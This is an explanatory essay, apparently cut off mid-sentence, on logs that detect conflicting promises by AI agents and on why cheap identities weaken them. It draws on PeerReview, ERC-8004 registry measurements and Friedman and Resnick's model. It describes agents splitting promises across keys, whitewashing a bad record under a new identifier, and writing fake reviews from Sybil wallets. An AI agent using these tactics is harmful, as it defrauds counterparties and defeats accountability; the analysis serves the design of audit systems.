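# Cheap identities and the limits of logs that detect conflicting promises

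## What is an equivocation log, and why must it know who is speaking?

An equivocation log is a shared, append-only record of signed promises. Computer scientists say a party equivocates when it makes promises to different people that cannot all be true or all be kept, and the log's only purpose is to let readers find such conflicts and prove them to a stranger. The idea grew out of research on distributed systems, where a faulty machine may report one value to half the network and another to the rest. It matters more widely now that companies let AI agents buy, book and negotiate for them. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of shared records between firms, starts from the question of what evidence shows that an organisation has committed itself when its agent accepts a supplier's offer. Its example is an airline that needs accommodation after a flight disruption.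 Suppose a hotel's agent promises the same forty rooms to two airlines. If both promises are in a shared log with the hotel's signature, the airlines can prove the conflict.

An equivocation log can show that a party made conflicting promises only if both promises carry the same name. An identifier is the name, account or public key under which a promise is logged, and one party may hold many. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, add that responsibility for the agent's actions ultimately rests with the principal. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or engages to do part of its work, often with its own key. Most of the difficulties with equivocation logs arise because the log records identifiers, while blame, compensation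 and future trust concern principals.

### Keys, signatures and the log

A signature scheme gives its user two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out. Reid and colleagues explain that signing a record attaches a mark that only the holder of the private key can make and anyone can check. The signer therefore cannot plausibly disown a signed promise later. But the mathematics does not connect the key to a person or a firm. Anyone can generate a pair of keys without asking permission, and two pairs generated on the same laptop look as unrelated as two pairs generated on different computers.

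"Append-only" means that entries can join the log but cannot leave it or change. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built an accountability system for computer networks on this method. Entry $k$ in a machine's log has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ and some content $c_k$, and its fingerprint is

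$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)),$$

where the bars mean "joined to". The machine signs the pair $(s_k, h_k)$ and gives the result, which the designers call an authenticator, to whomever it is dealing with. One authenticator commits the machine to entry $k$ and to everything before it.

A shared log also has an operator, who may cheat by showing different histories to different readers. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, calls this equivocation. It can be detected by comparing the operator's signed summaries of the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the public logs that list website certificates, finds that an honest monitor can detect an operator with two histories if it is given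 those summaries. The comparison works because everyone who relies on the log already has the operator's public key and can tell that both histories came from the same operator. The parties whose promises are recorded in the log may not be tied to a single known key.

### How two promises become a proof

A party that equivocates behaves as if it were running several copies of the protocol at once. *Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems* (2022), a mathematical treatment of faulty distributed systems, therefore counts two messages as evidence of equivocation if their sender could not have sent both in any single run of the protocol.

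Sometimes the two messages are enough to prove a conflict. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) describes a system in which a participant should make only one proposal per round. Two different proposals for the same round bearing the same participant's signature form a "proof of fraud", which any other participant can assemble from those two messages alone. Promises of a particular hotel room on a particular night work the same way.

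Promises about a stock of interchangeable goods are harder to check, because whether two of them conflict depends on what happened in between. A warehouse may properly promise the same pallet twice if the first customer has sent it back. Parties also revise their statements openly, and the standard by Birkholz and colleagues lets an issuer register an amended statement when its view changes. So besides signatures, users of an equivocation log need an agreed rule about which promises exclude each other, and often a trustworthy record of the order of events to apply the rule to.

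Proving a conflict also requires someone to hold both promises. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), on protocols that keep copies of a database in agreement, points out that a culprit may withhold one of two conflicting statements to keep others from assembling the proof. The withheld statement does the culprit little good in those protocols, but in commerce a promise made privately to one customer can still bring in that customer's money. This is why the record is shared.

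### Ten units, two clients

Haeberlen and colleagues explain their system with a toy protocol. A server has 10 units of a resource such as storage, and a client asks for $k$ units. If at least $k$ units are free, the server must grant them and subtract $k$ from the number available. Otherwise, it holds the request until enough units are returned. Client A asks server B for 8 units and receives a signed grant of 8. Before A releases any, client C asks B for 5 and receives a signed grant of 5. B has now promised 13 units but has only 10.

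A's record contains a request for 8 and a grant of 8, and C's contains a request for 5 and a grant of 5. Each grant is what a correct server would have sent, so neither client can find anything wrong in its own record. They can expose B only by combining the two records.

B might try to defeat the comparison by recording both grants in a single log. An auditor replays that log through a reference copy of the server's program. The program grants 8, has 2 left, and waits when C requests 5. B's log shows a grant where the program waited, which proves that B did not follow the program. B cannot hide the mismatch by inserting an invented release from A, because PeerReview requires every entry for a received message to include an authenticator signed by the sender.

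Suppose instead that B keeps two logs, one to show A and one to show C, each valid on its own. A and C must forward the authenticators B signed to B's witnesses, a small group of other machines that audit B. A witness that holds authenticators from both logs demands the entries that connect them, and B can supply these for every pair it has signed only if it has kept a single log. B gains little by refusing to answer, because the other machines then treat it as suspect until it does.

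Identity aside, the clients, or someone acting for them, must have permission to compare the promises. *From Conversations to Commitments* finds that when parties may not see one another's terms, the shared record shrinks to separate two-party channels, and only a central hub holds them all. Two airlines with confidential hotel contracts would therefore depend on the hub to notice the double booking.

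### The same server with two keys

Suppose B's owner generates a second key pair and now has two identifiers, B1 and B2. The owner signs A's grant as B1 and C's grant as B2. Both identifiers share one disk, which still has 10 units.

| Signed as | Grants in the log | Units left on replay | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one key | 8 to A, then 5 to C | 2, which is too few for C | Conflict proved |
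| B1 | 8 to A | 2 | Consistent |
| B2 | 5 to C | 5 | Consistent |

The auditor who replays B1's log starts the reference program with 10 units, as the protocol prescribes for every server, and ends with 2. The auditor of B2's log also starts with 10 and ends with 5. A's authenticator goes to B1's witnesses and C's goes to B2's, and no witness has a reason to demand entries joining two logs that appear to belong to different servers. If A and C compare their records, as they did before, they find two suppliers that each granted less than their capacity. The longer technical report on PeerReview, by Haeberlen and colleagues, defines a correct node, roughly, as one whose outputs its own program could have produced from its inputs. B1 and B2 both satisfy this definition, so there is no longer a proof against either of them.

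An auditor can check that the outstanding grants under each identifier add up to no more than 10. But the clients need to know that the outstanding grants of each *owner* add up to no more than the owner has. The two checks agree when every owner has exactly one identifier. An owner with one 10-unit disk and $m$ identifiers can promise $10m$ units and pass every audit, so each extra identifier lets the owner promise another 10 units it doesn't have.

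An auditor cannot tell from a log of messages whether B2 has a disk of its own. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that a machine's reports about the world outside the network are difficult to verify, and give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A claim to own 10 units of storage is the same sort of report, and refuting it would require evidence about the disk.

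The designers addressed this problem. "An accountable system requires strong node identities", they write in their introduction, because a faulty machine could otherwise escape responsibility by taking a different identity after its exposure. They therefore assume that each machine has a key pair bound to a unique identifier. They say the binding could use certificates or any other method that prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. John Douceur showed in 2002 that participants cannot in general rule out such attacks without a central authority. The designers' stated reason covers only a culprit who changes names after getting caught, whereas the owner of B1 and B2 never gets caught. The second case seems more worrying, but the assumption of unique identifiers covers both.

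Identity also matters for auditors. PeerReview needs at least one correct machine among each server and its witnesses. For its strongest guarantee, it sets the number of witnesses from an assumed upper limit on the share of faulty machines. With 100 machines and a limit of 10 per cent, each server has 10 witnesses. A party that adds 100 identifiers of its own to this network controls at least half of the 200, and may well control the witnesses that audit its own machines.

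### Whitewashing, promise splitting and delegation

A party with more than one identifier can therefore evade an equivocation log in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

Whitewashing means dropping an identifier that has a bad record and returning under a new one. The log can still detect the conflict, because B signs both grants with one key and the clients can compare them to obtain valid proof. Haeberlen and colleagues observe that an exposed machine stays exposed forever, since anyone can verify the evidence even after the old log entries have gone. But that evidence applies to a key its owner no longer uses, so the log loses its power to deter. PeerReview's designers expected the threat of exclusion and public embarrassment to keep operators honest, and neither does much to deter an owner who can quickly start again under a new key. Reid and colleagues describe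 the same problem among AI agents on the open internet, where no authority issues identities and an agent can defect, then present itself as a different agent at the next encounter. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes attaching violations to the operator's identifier, so that they follow the operator when an agent registers again. This is a sensible solution as long as the operator cannot also register under a new identifier.

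Promise splitting, the trick with B1 and B2, means making conflicting promises under different identifiers held by one party. It defeats detection because no identifier contradicts itself. It also leaves the culprit with no bad record to escape, so the owner can keep both identifiers for years, build a good reputation under each, and keep selling the same disk twice until both customers want to fill it at the same time. Even then, each customer has a complaint against a different supplier for failing to deliver, and neither has proof of a double promise.

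The rule needs identifiers because a conflict that proves misconduct under one issuer's name is ordinary disagreement under two. Without them, every pair of incompatible statements would count as misconduct, including innocent ones. Two security researchers may honestly disagree about whether a program is safe, and two rival hotels may both promise an airline the best rate in town. Birkholz and colleagues therefore allow different issuers to make conflicting statements about the same item and leave readers to decide whom they trust. An "issuer" in their standard is only an identifier that represents an organisation, a device, a user or some other entity.

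Stronger signatures do not help, because the splitter does not need to forge anything. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which sets out a formal identity scheme for autonomous agents, proves that an attacker cannot pass as an agent that has already registered. The theorem does not cover an attacker who creates many new, valid identities, and the scheme relies on the cost of registration to limit this. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of trust between agents and blockchains, reports that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct entities.

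Delegation to sub-agents produces the same pattern in the log, often without any dishonesty. Giving separate agents separate keys is good security practice. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving every agent an identity distinct from that of its user and of the agent that started it, so that an attacker who takes over one agent does not gain the authority of all of them. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, a parent agent requests a credential for a child agent, and the system generates a new key pair for it. Suppose the hotel's agent starts one sub-agent per airline, and each promises the last forty rooms without knowing about the other. Neither sub-agent has contradicted itself, so a reader of the log can see the conflict only after learning that both act for the same hotel.

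Delegation defeats attribution. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's national identity layer for agents, divides accountability into two links, one from an action to the agent that performed it and one from the agent to its principal. A signature supplies the first link. The second needs separate evidence, which an honest principal may be willing to supply, whereas a party splitting its promises has every reason to hide the connection. In *InterSAGE*, a child's credential leads back through its parent's to a common root, so a reader with access to the credentials could connect the two sub-agents.

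Existing systems do not reliably keep that evidence. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, concludes that no deployed protocol can prove which human principal authorised an action once three or four delegations separate the two. A May 2026 IETF draft on audit records also notes that current mechanisms do not represent delegation consistently.

Under one proposal, conflicting promises could go undetected. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the standard by Birkholz and colleagues to record what AI agents do, including the contracts they make. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agent, assigns each agent an identifier, and each identifier has its own hash chain. Every record must name the operator, and the log must already have registered the operator's signing key and tied it to an organisation. The fields for the principal and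 for the chain of delegation are optional. An auditor could therefore compare the promises of two agents with the same operator, though the rules for checking a single chain would not prompt anyone to do so. If one principal engages agents from two operators and both leave the optional fields blank, the auditor has no recorded link between the agents by which to match their promises.

### Uniqueness per recorder

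PeerReview, from 2007, was designed with file servers and email in mind. The same limit reappears in a 2026 design for AI workflows, which tries to block contradictions instead of exposing them afterwards. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) considers chains of AI calls, searches and other tools that run on machines with different owners. The machine that executes a stage, which Alimoğlu calls the recorder, enters fingerprints of its input and output on a blockchain so that others can later rerun the stage and challenge the result. A dishonest recorder might try to enter two different outputs for the same job and choose between them later.

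To stop this, each entry carries an execution identifier,

$$\mathrm{eid}_i = H(w \,\|\, i \,\|\, H(x_i)),$$

where $w$ is the workflow, $i$ the position of the stage within it and $x_i$ the stage's input. The registry accepts at most one entry for each pair of recorder and execution identifier. Alimoğlu tried it on a public test network. When a recorder submitted a conflicting claim about an execution it had already reported, the registry refused it, even though the new claim carried a higher sequence number.

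The guarantee is limited because, in Alimoğlu's words, "Uniqueness holds only per (recorder, eid)", where eid is the execution identifier. Two recorders can enter conflicting claims about one execution, and the rule doesn't distinguish two rival machines from one owner with two keys. A single recorder can also enter one run twice by describing it as two different stages or workflows, since the recorder computes the execution identifier itself and nobody vouches for the inputs. A further test also produced the withheld-statement problem. A recorder cut off from the blockchain signed two continuations of its own history and disclosed only one, and the public record remained consistent.

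To fix the duplicate claims, Alimoğlu suggests a signature from the dispatcher, the party that hands out the work, though the design does not assume one. The dispatcher, rather than the recorder, would then provide the assurance that each job has one record, and would have to know which recorder received which job.

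## How cheap is a new identity for an AI agent?

An agent gains from splitting its promises across identifiers only if a second identifier costs less than the extra promise brings in. In a log that accepts any public key, the identifier is free. Some systems for dealings between strangers' agents add a registration step. One is ERC-8004, a public registry standard whose use researchers have measured. Anyone may register there without naming a principal or putting down a deposit.

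### What registering involves

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to help an agent decide whether to deal with another agent it has never met. It went live on 29 January 2026, and it runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. The standard defines an Identity Registry that numbers agents, a Reputation Registry that collects feedback about them, and a Validation Registry for independent checks of their work.

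An owner first needs a wallet, which is a key pair with an address that can hold money and sign transactions. The owner then calls a function named "register", according to a guide from Alchemy, which provides tools for blockchain developers. The registry creates a token, and the token's serial number becomes the agent's number. That number, the name of the chain and the registry's address together identify the agent uniquely. The token also carries a link to a registration file, in which the owner can describe the agent and list its services and where others can reach them. The owner may leave the link empty and doesn't have to fill it in later.

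*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payments between agents, argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Only the owner's wallet address is guaranteed to appear in an ERC-8004 registration. The owner writes everything else, and nobody checks who the owner is.

The token uses the same format as the collectible tokens known as NFTs, and the text of the standard on Ethereum's own site presents agents' immediate transferability as an advantage. An owner can transfer an agent's number with its feedback attached, so identities can be sold. In an equivocation log, an ERC-8004 number therefore identifies a particular owner only as of a particular date. Two conflicting promises under one number might come from different owners, such as a seller in March and a buyer in June.

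One agent can also hold several numbers, because each blockchain has its own registry. The registration file has a field for listing an agent's numbers elsewhere, but the entries are unverified and few owners use it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of the registry, found only 629 agents whose files declared registrations on two or more main networks.

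### Half a million registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the registration files, recorded the transaction fees and traced payments to agents. They left out the Validation Registry, which had not yet gone live on these networks. Their data contain 173,473 registered agents.

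| Xiong and colleagues, to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share registered in batches | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Share with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
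| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Judging by the registry, most of these identities have no working agent behind them. The paper's abstract describes the 3, 4 and 15 per cent as agents with a live service, but the study checked only whether a valid file declared a service, so the share that would answer a request may be smaller. In a finer classification, Xiong and colleagues found that only 0.9 per cent of the whole population had fairly complete files and owners who had done some upkeep after setting them up.

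An unused registration is still a usable identifier. Its owner could wait to fill in its file until they needed it for trading, when the registration would already be months old. An owner with a stock of unused registrations could easily mislead an agent that trusted old identifiers more than new ones.

Later counts are much higher. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August, using totals from a public registry interface. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since revised to cover the period to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations on 16 networks from the blockchains' own records. The three totals should not be read as a growth curve, because the sources evidently count differently. The August count for Ethereum is 29,172, below the 32,343 that Xiong and colleagues found in May, and the August count for Base is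 also lower than the May one. Growth on BNB Smart Chain is hard to doubt. The two studies that used blockchain records counted 90,145 registrations there in May and 324,450 by September, an increase of roughly 2,100 a day.

### One wallet with many agents, or many wallets with one

On Ethereum, a few owners registered agents in bulk. 446 transactions, 2.6 per cent of the total, created 15,607 agents, and the largest created 182. On BNB Smart Chain, almost every agent was registered in its own transaction, and the top 1 per cent of wallets held only 12.1 per cent of agents. Judged by wallets alone, ownership is concentrated among a few bulk registrants on Ethereum and widely spread on BNB Smart Chain.

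The registration files make that second impression doubtful. Xiong and colleagues compared the agents' self-descriptions and found the same sentence, about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. That is around half of the chain's registrations at the time. Tens of thousands of separate people may have used the same tool and kept its default text, or far fewer people may have run a script that made a new wallet for each agent. The ownership figures would look much the same in either case.

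*Web3 x AI Agents* finds the same contrast across more networks. BNB Smart Chain averages 1.2 registrations per address across 264,877 registering addresses, while Avalanche averages 33.5 across only 54. The survey describes the pattern of many wallets with one agent each as consistent with airdrop farming, in which people open many accounts to collect the free tokens a project gives its early users. If so, many people already have the skills and software to run large numbers of wallets that look unrelated, though they use them to collect free tokens, not to double-sell.

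The bulk registrations on Ethereum are the easier problem for an equivocation log because they share an owner's address that anyone can read. An auditor could group agents by wallet and compare promises across each group, at least until the tokens changed hands. A party that intends to make conflicting promises under different identities would avoid this by using a separate wallet for each identifier. The concentration figures therefore measure only the multiple identities that owners did not hide, and give little indication of how many parties hold identities they would prefer to keep apart.

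Ethereum is the most expensive of these networks to register on, by an order of magnitude, yet it ranks third in registrations and averages 4.5 per address. *Web3 x AI Agents* concludes that registration fees are ineffective against owners who register many agents from one wallet. That seems too strong, since an owner who registers forty agents pays the fee forty times, whether from one wallet or many. Ethereum's figures show that its present fees are too low to discourage bulk registration, but they don't show what a higher fee would do.

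### A rule against rating oneself

The Reputation Registry runs on a contract, a program that rejects feedback on an agent from that agent's owner or authorised operators. Any other address may leave feedback, with no deposit and no proof that it has ever dealt with the agent. Because the contract can compare addresses but not identify who holds them, an owner can praise their own agent by sending a little money to a new wallet and writing the review from there.

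Xiong and colleagues work out how many false reviews it takes to change a score. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, and an attacker wants to raise the average to $\tau$ using only ratings at the maximum, $v_{\max}$. The number needed is

$$k = n\,\frac{\tau - m}{v_{\max} - \tau}.$$

An agent with five ratings that average 84 out of 100 needs three more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Real agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each chain could reach 90 with just one. The registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating that is high enough can lift any average. On Base, one rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. Limiting each wallet to one rating per agent would do little by itself, because an attacker who needs $k$ ratings could use $k$ wallets, and each new wallet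 costs only the fees to set it up and fund it.

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were the same party by tracing the source of each wallet's first funds. A new wallet on these chains normally needs some of the chain's currency before it can pay a fee, and the transfer that supplies it is public. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, the method groups B and C under A. It also joins groups across chains when the same address funded them. Reviewers who share a source count as Sybils, and they make up 73.6 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base.

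Those shares could be too high. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, so strangers who bought their first coins there can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they describe no such exclusion for exchanges. The method would also miss an operator who funded each wallet from a different source.

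Some of the groups are hard to explain as coincidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. At the median fee, those 800 reviews would have cost a little over two dollars, not counting the cost of setting up the wallets. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback on that chain.

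It is less clear that these reviewers were trying to deceive anyone. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged feedback, scores on Ethereum fell by a median of 7.0 points among agents that had some feedback left, as one would expect if owners had been praising their own agents. But scores rose by medians of 10.3 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9.0 on Base. The most common score from the group of 20 wallets was 70, which is not a strong recommendation. An automated rating service that spread its work over several wallets would produce similar data. Either way, a reader who took each wallet for an independent customer would be misled. Without the flagged feedback, 89.4 per cent of rated agents on Base have no reviews.

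*Web3 x AI Agents* counted 505,567 feedback entries by September from only 21,872 addresses, and found that a single address had written every entry on one network, Gnosis. Requiring evidence of a real transaction would make fake reviews more expensive. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but hardly anyone uses it. On the three chains that Xiong and colleagues studied, between 95 and 100 per cent of feedback had neither a payment record nor a link to a task.

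### Owners, wallets and principals

The blockchain registries cannot provide a count of the people behind their agents, but one exists for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to the site's exposed database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that it held more than 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast an owner could register agents, so a simple script could add them in bulk. The average might therefore reflect thousands of owners with dozens of agents each, or a few owners who registered most of the agents by script.

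Having many identities is often legitimate. A company may want one agent for bookings and another for refunds, each with its own key. Some platforms register agents in bulk and then transfer them to customers, which alone would put hundreds of agents in one wallet for a time. So a wallet with 182 new agents might belong to a spammer or to a hosting company with 182 clients.

The second possibility affects estimates of how many parties there are. *Web3 x AI Agents* counts 321,100 registering addresses and treats this as an upper limit on the number of distinct parties, because the same address may appear on several networks. That is reasonable if every address acts for one party, but one platform's address may act for hundreds of principals, so the count does not limit the number of principals. Nobody can work out that number from the number of wallets without outside information, and an estimate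 could be too high or too low.

None of these studies measures conflicting promises. ERC-8004 records identities and opinions about them, but it doesn't record promises, such as an agent promising forty rooms to an airline. Measuring promise splitting would require the promises themselves and independent evidence of which agents share a principal.

Conflicting promises may also be rare so far. Jin and colleagues examined payments on Base through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically, and found 11.64 million payments in 30 days, with an average value of 5.5 cents. At that size, a double promise would earn almost nothing, and a buyer who pays on the spot for a single data request doesn't hold a promise long enough to be cheated. The incentive grows when agents start to reserve hotel rooms or cargo space weeks ahead, because a second wallet costs no more when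 its owner's promises are worth more.

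## What does everyone pay when a bad record can be dropped?

Nobody can tell a whitewasher, who has dropped a key with a bad record, from an honest newcomer. But other parties can make a fresh start less attractive by treating all newcomers worse. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove that if names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which newcomers are treated poorly until they have a record.

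Friedman and Resnick quote a 1998 *New York Times* report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. Someone who said she was 15 deceived its 400 or so members for months. Afterwards, the members agreed to give a coordinator information to confirm that they were such parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers, who had nothing to do with the deception.

### The model

In each period, $M$ players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever the other player does, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 2 from the other's, so each defection lowers the pair's total payoff by 1.

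At the end of every period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave for reasons of their own, and the same number arrive. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, but they stay for $1/\alpha$ periods on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 10 periods, so a player who always cooperates, with partners who do the same, can expect a total payoff of 10. Friedman and Resnick score an arrangement by $V$, the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

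Anyone can look up the complete history of which identifiers met and what each of them did, much as if an equivocation log caught every broken promise. However, the history lists players only by identifier, and players can freely switch to a new one at the start of each period. A player who does this looks exactly like a new arrival to everyone else.

Players also take the wrong action by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, defecting when they mean to cooperate or the reverse. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player whose connection fails during a losing game, which looks like bad sportsmanship to the opponent. A small share of players who enjoy causing trouble would have much the same effect. Players also lose their identifiers by accident with probability $\varepsilon$ and have to start again with new ones. Without this assumption, players could count the new names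 in each period, and an extra name would show that somebody had cheated and come back.

### Punishing the offender, or everyone

If names are fixed, everyone can follow a simple rule. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept to the rule last time, and defect for one period against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, if still in the game. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and with no errors, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is more than the gain. The rule also tolerates mistakes, because only the player who made the mistake suffers for it. Friedman and Resnick show that $V$ is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ if $\alpha$ is below 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1.

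The same rule fails when new identifiers are free. Every period, a cheat can take the extra unit and then pick a new identifier, and others will cooperate again because the cheat looks like a newcomer.

Collective punishment avoids the problem by ignoring names. Once anyone defects, everybody defects from then on. The cheat can't escape by changing names, because nobody cooperates anymore. Without errors, this supports full cooperation as long as $\alpha$ is at most one half. But a single error ends cooperation for good, so the long-run average payoff falls to 0 for any error rate above zero.

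The community could instead punish for a limited number of periods and then forgive. This helps if errors are very rare compared with the size of the group. But in a market of 1,000 players with a 1 per cent error rate, about ten players make an error each period, and the chance of an error-free period is less than one in 20,000. Everyone would be punishing almost all the time, and a player who expects punishment anyway has no reason to behave. Friedman and Resnick add that a malicious person who could bring down a market alone would probably do it for fun.

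### Newcomers who pay dues

The remaining approach is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". When an established player in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player may defect. Two newcomers cooperate, as do two established players in good standing. Other players defect against anyone who breaks these rules until that person takes a new name and starts over as a newcomer.

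In practice, dues can take the form of worse terms for newcomers, which need not look like cheating. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards online for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send the card first. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes a harsher version in Sporas, an older rating system that started newcomers at the minimum reputation, so no one could have a worse record than a newcomer.

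Established players need not collect dues every time. In the model a public random draw at the start of each period decides whether they do, and the probability is just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. To find it, consider a player who cheats, gains 1 and, with probability $1-\alpha$, is still there in the next period under a new name. If dues are in force, this player loses 2 on meeting an established player, who defects instead of cooperating. On meeting another newcomer, the player loses 1, the amount an established player would have collected. In a large population with very few errors, a share $\alpha$ of the players are newcomers, so if dues apply with probability $\hat q$ the expected loss equals the gain when

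$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat q\,\bigl[\,2(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\bigr] = 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \hat q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this gives about 0.58. The cost to the whole group follows directly. A given player is an established player facing a newcomer with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and then defects with probability $\hat q$. Each defection destroys one unit, so the average payoff is

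$$V = 1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\hat q = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, $V$ is about 0.947. Over an average lifetime of 10 periods, a player earns about 9.47 instead of 10, a loss of 0.53.

A newcomer's expected dues in the first period are about 1.05, which is more than the whole payoff from a period of cooperation, so the average newcomer ends that period slightly worse off than if they hadn't played. Those who stay recover about half of this later by collecting dues from others, and the remaining 0.53 goes to no one.

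The total depends on how fast the population turns over:

| Exit rate $\alpha$ | Average lifetime in periods | Periods with dues | Average payoff $V$ | Loss per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 0.857 | 0.57 |

A player's total loss hardly changes with the length of their lifetime, because it comes mainly from one bad start. That loss is half a per cent of what a player with 100 periods could earn and 14 per cent of what a player with only four could earn.

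### Why no other arrangement does much better

Imposing dues on honest newcomers seems wasteful, since they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick found that imposing dues only after a period in which somebody cheated also works, but avoids almost none of this waste in a large population, because somebody cheats in nearly every period.

An even subtler rule could raise the dues with the number of defections. Suppose 10,000 players each slip with probability 1 per cent. A typical period will have around 100 accidental defections, give or take about ten, so one deliberate defection won't stand out. A cheat who plans to return under a new name can therefore expect almost the same treatment as a newcomer would have received if the cheat had not defected. A strategy might make everyone's treatment depend on the defections of a few particular players, but the proof shows that these can be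 only a small fraction of newcomers.

Ordinary newcomers must therefore do worse than established players, by enough to deter cheating. A player who cheats gains 1 and faces the consequences only with probability $1-\alpha$, so the future of a player in good standing must be worth at least $1/(1-\alpha)$ more than a newcomer's, or about 1.11 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

The rest of the proof shows how to create that gap with the least waste. Every defection destroys one unit of payoff, whoever commits it. If a newcomer defects against another newcomer, newcomers as a group lose that unit and established players gain nothing. If an established player defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the same waste produces a wider gap. The gap narrows when established players defect against each other or newcomers defect against them. The least wasteful arrangement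 therefore has only established players defecting, and only against newcomers, as they do when collecting dues. Any other arrangement that performs nearly as well must work the same way.

This gives the main theorem. For $\alpha$ below 0.3, the best "stable value" that any equilibrium can achieve with free names is

$$SV = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

whereas with fixed names it is 1. An equilibrium here is an arrangement in which no player can gain by departing from it alone.

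Friedman and Resnick define the stable value as a limit taken in a particular order. They first let the population grow while the error rate stays the same, and only then let the error rate shrink towards zero:

$$SV = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\lim_{M\to\infty} V^*(\varepsilon, M),$$

where $V^*$ is the best average payoff that any equilibrium achieves for a given error rate and population. In plain words, individual mistakes are rare, but the market is so big that some are always happening. Taking the limits in the other order would describe a market where mistakes are so rare that a whole period usually passes without one, and there collective punishment looks much better than it should. The choice can reverse a result completely. For a related game in which players are entirely anonymous, Friedman and Resnick report that one order gives full cooperation and the other gives none. Theirs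 seems the right order for a log with many thousands of agents, some of which will be malfunctioning at any moment.

### Charging for names

An entry fee for each identifier could replace the dues imposed on newcomers. It deters cheating in the same way, since a cheat who takes a new name must pay again, and it lets established players trust newcomers from the start. The fee also wastes nothing, because another party receives the money. A slow registration process would deter cheats too, but the time people spend on it is lost.

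Friedman and Resnick first suppose that each period's fees go to everyone who played in the previous period. On average, players who keep one name then get their fee back. But the payments may encourage people to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect to leave early won't recover their fee.

The operator could keep the fees or give them to charity instead. This avoids both problems, but money matters more to some players than to others. Friedman and Resnick describe this with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A player who pays a fee $F$ has a lifetime payoff of

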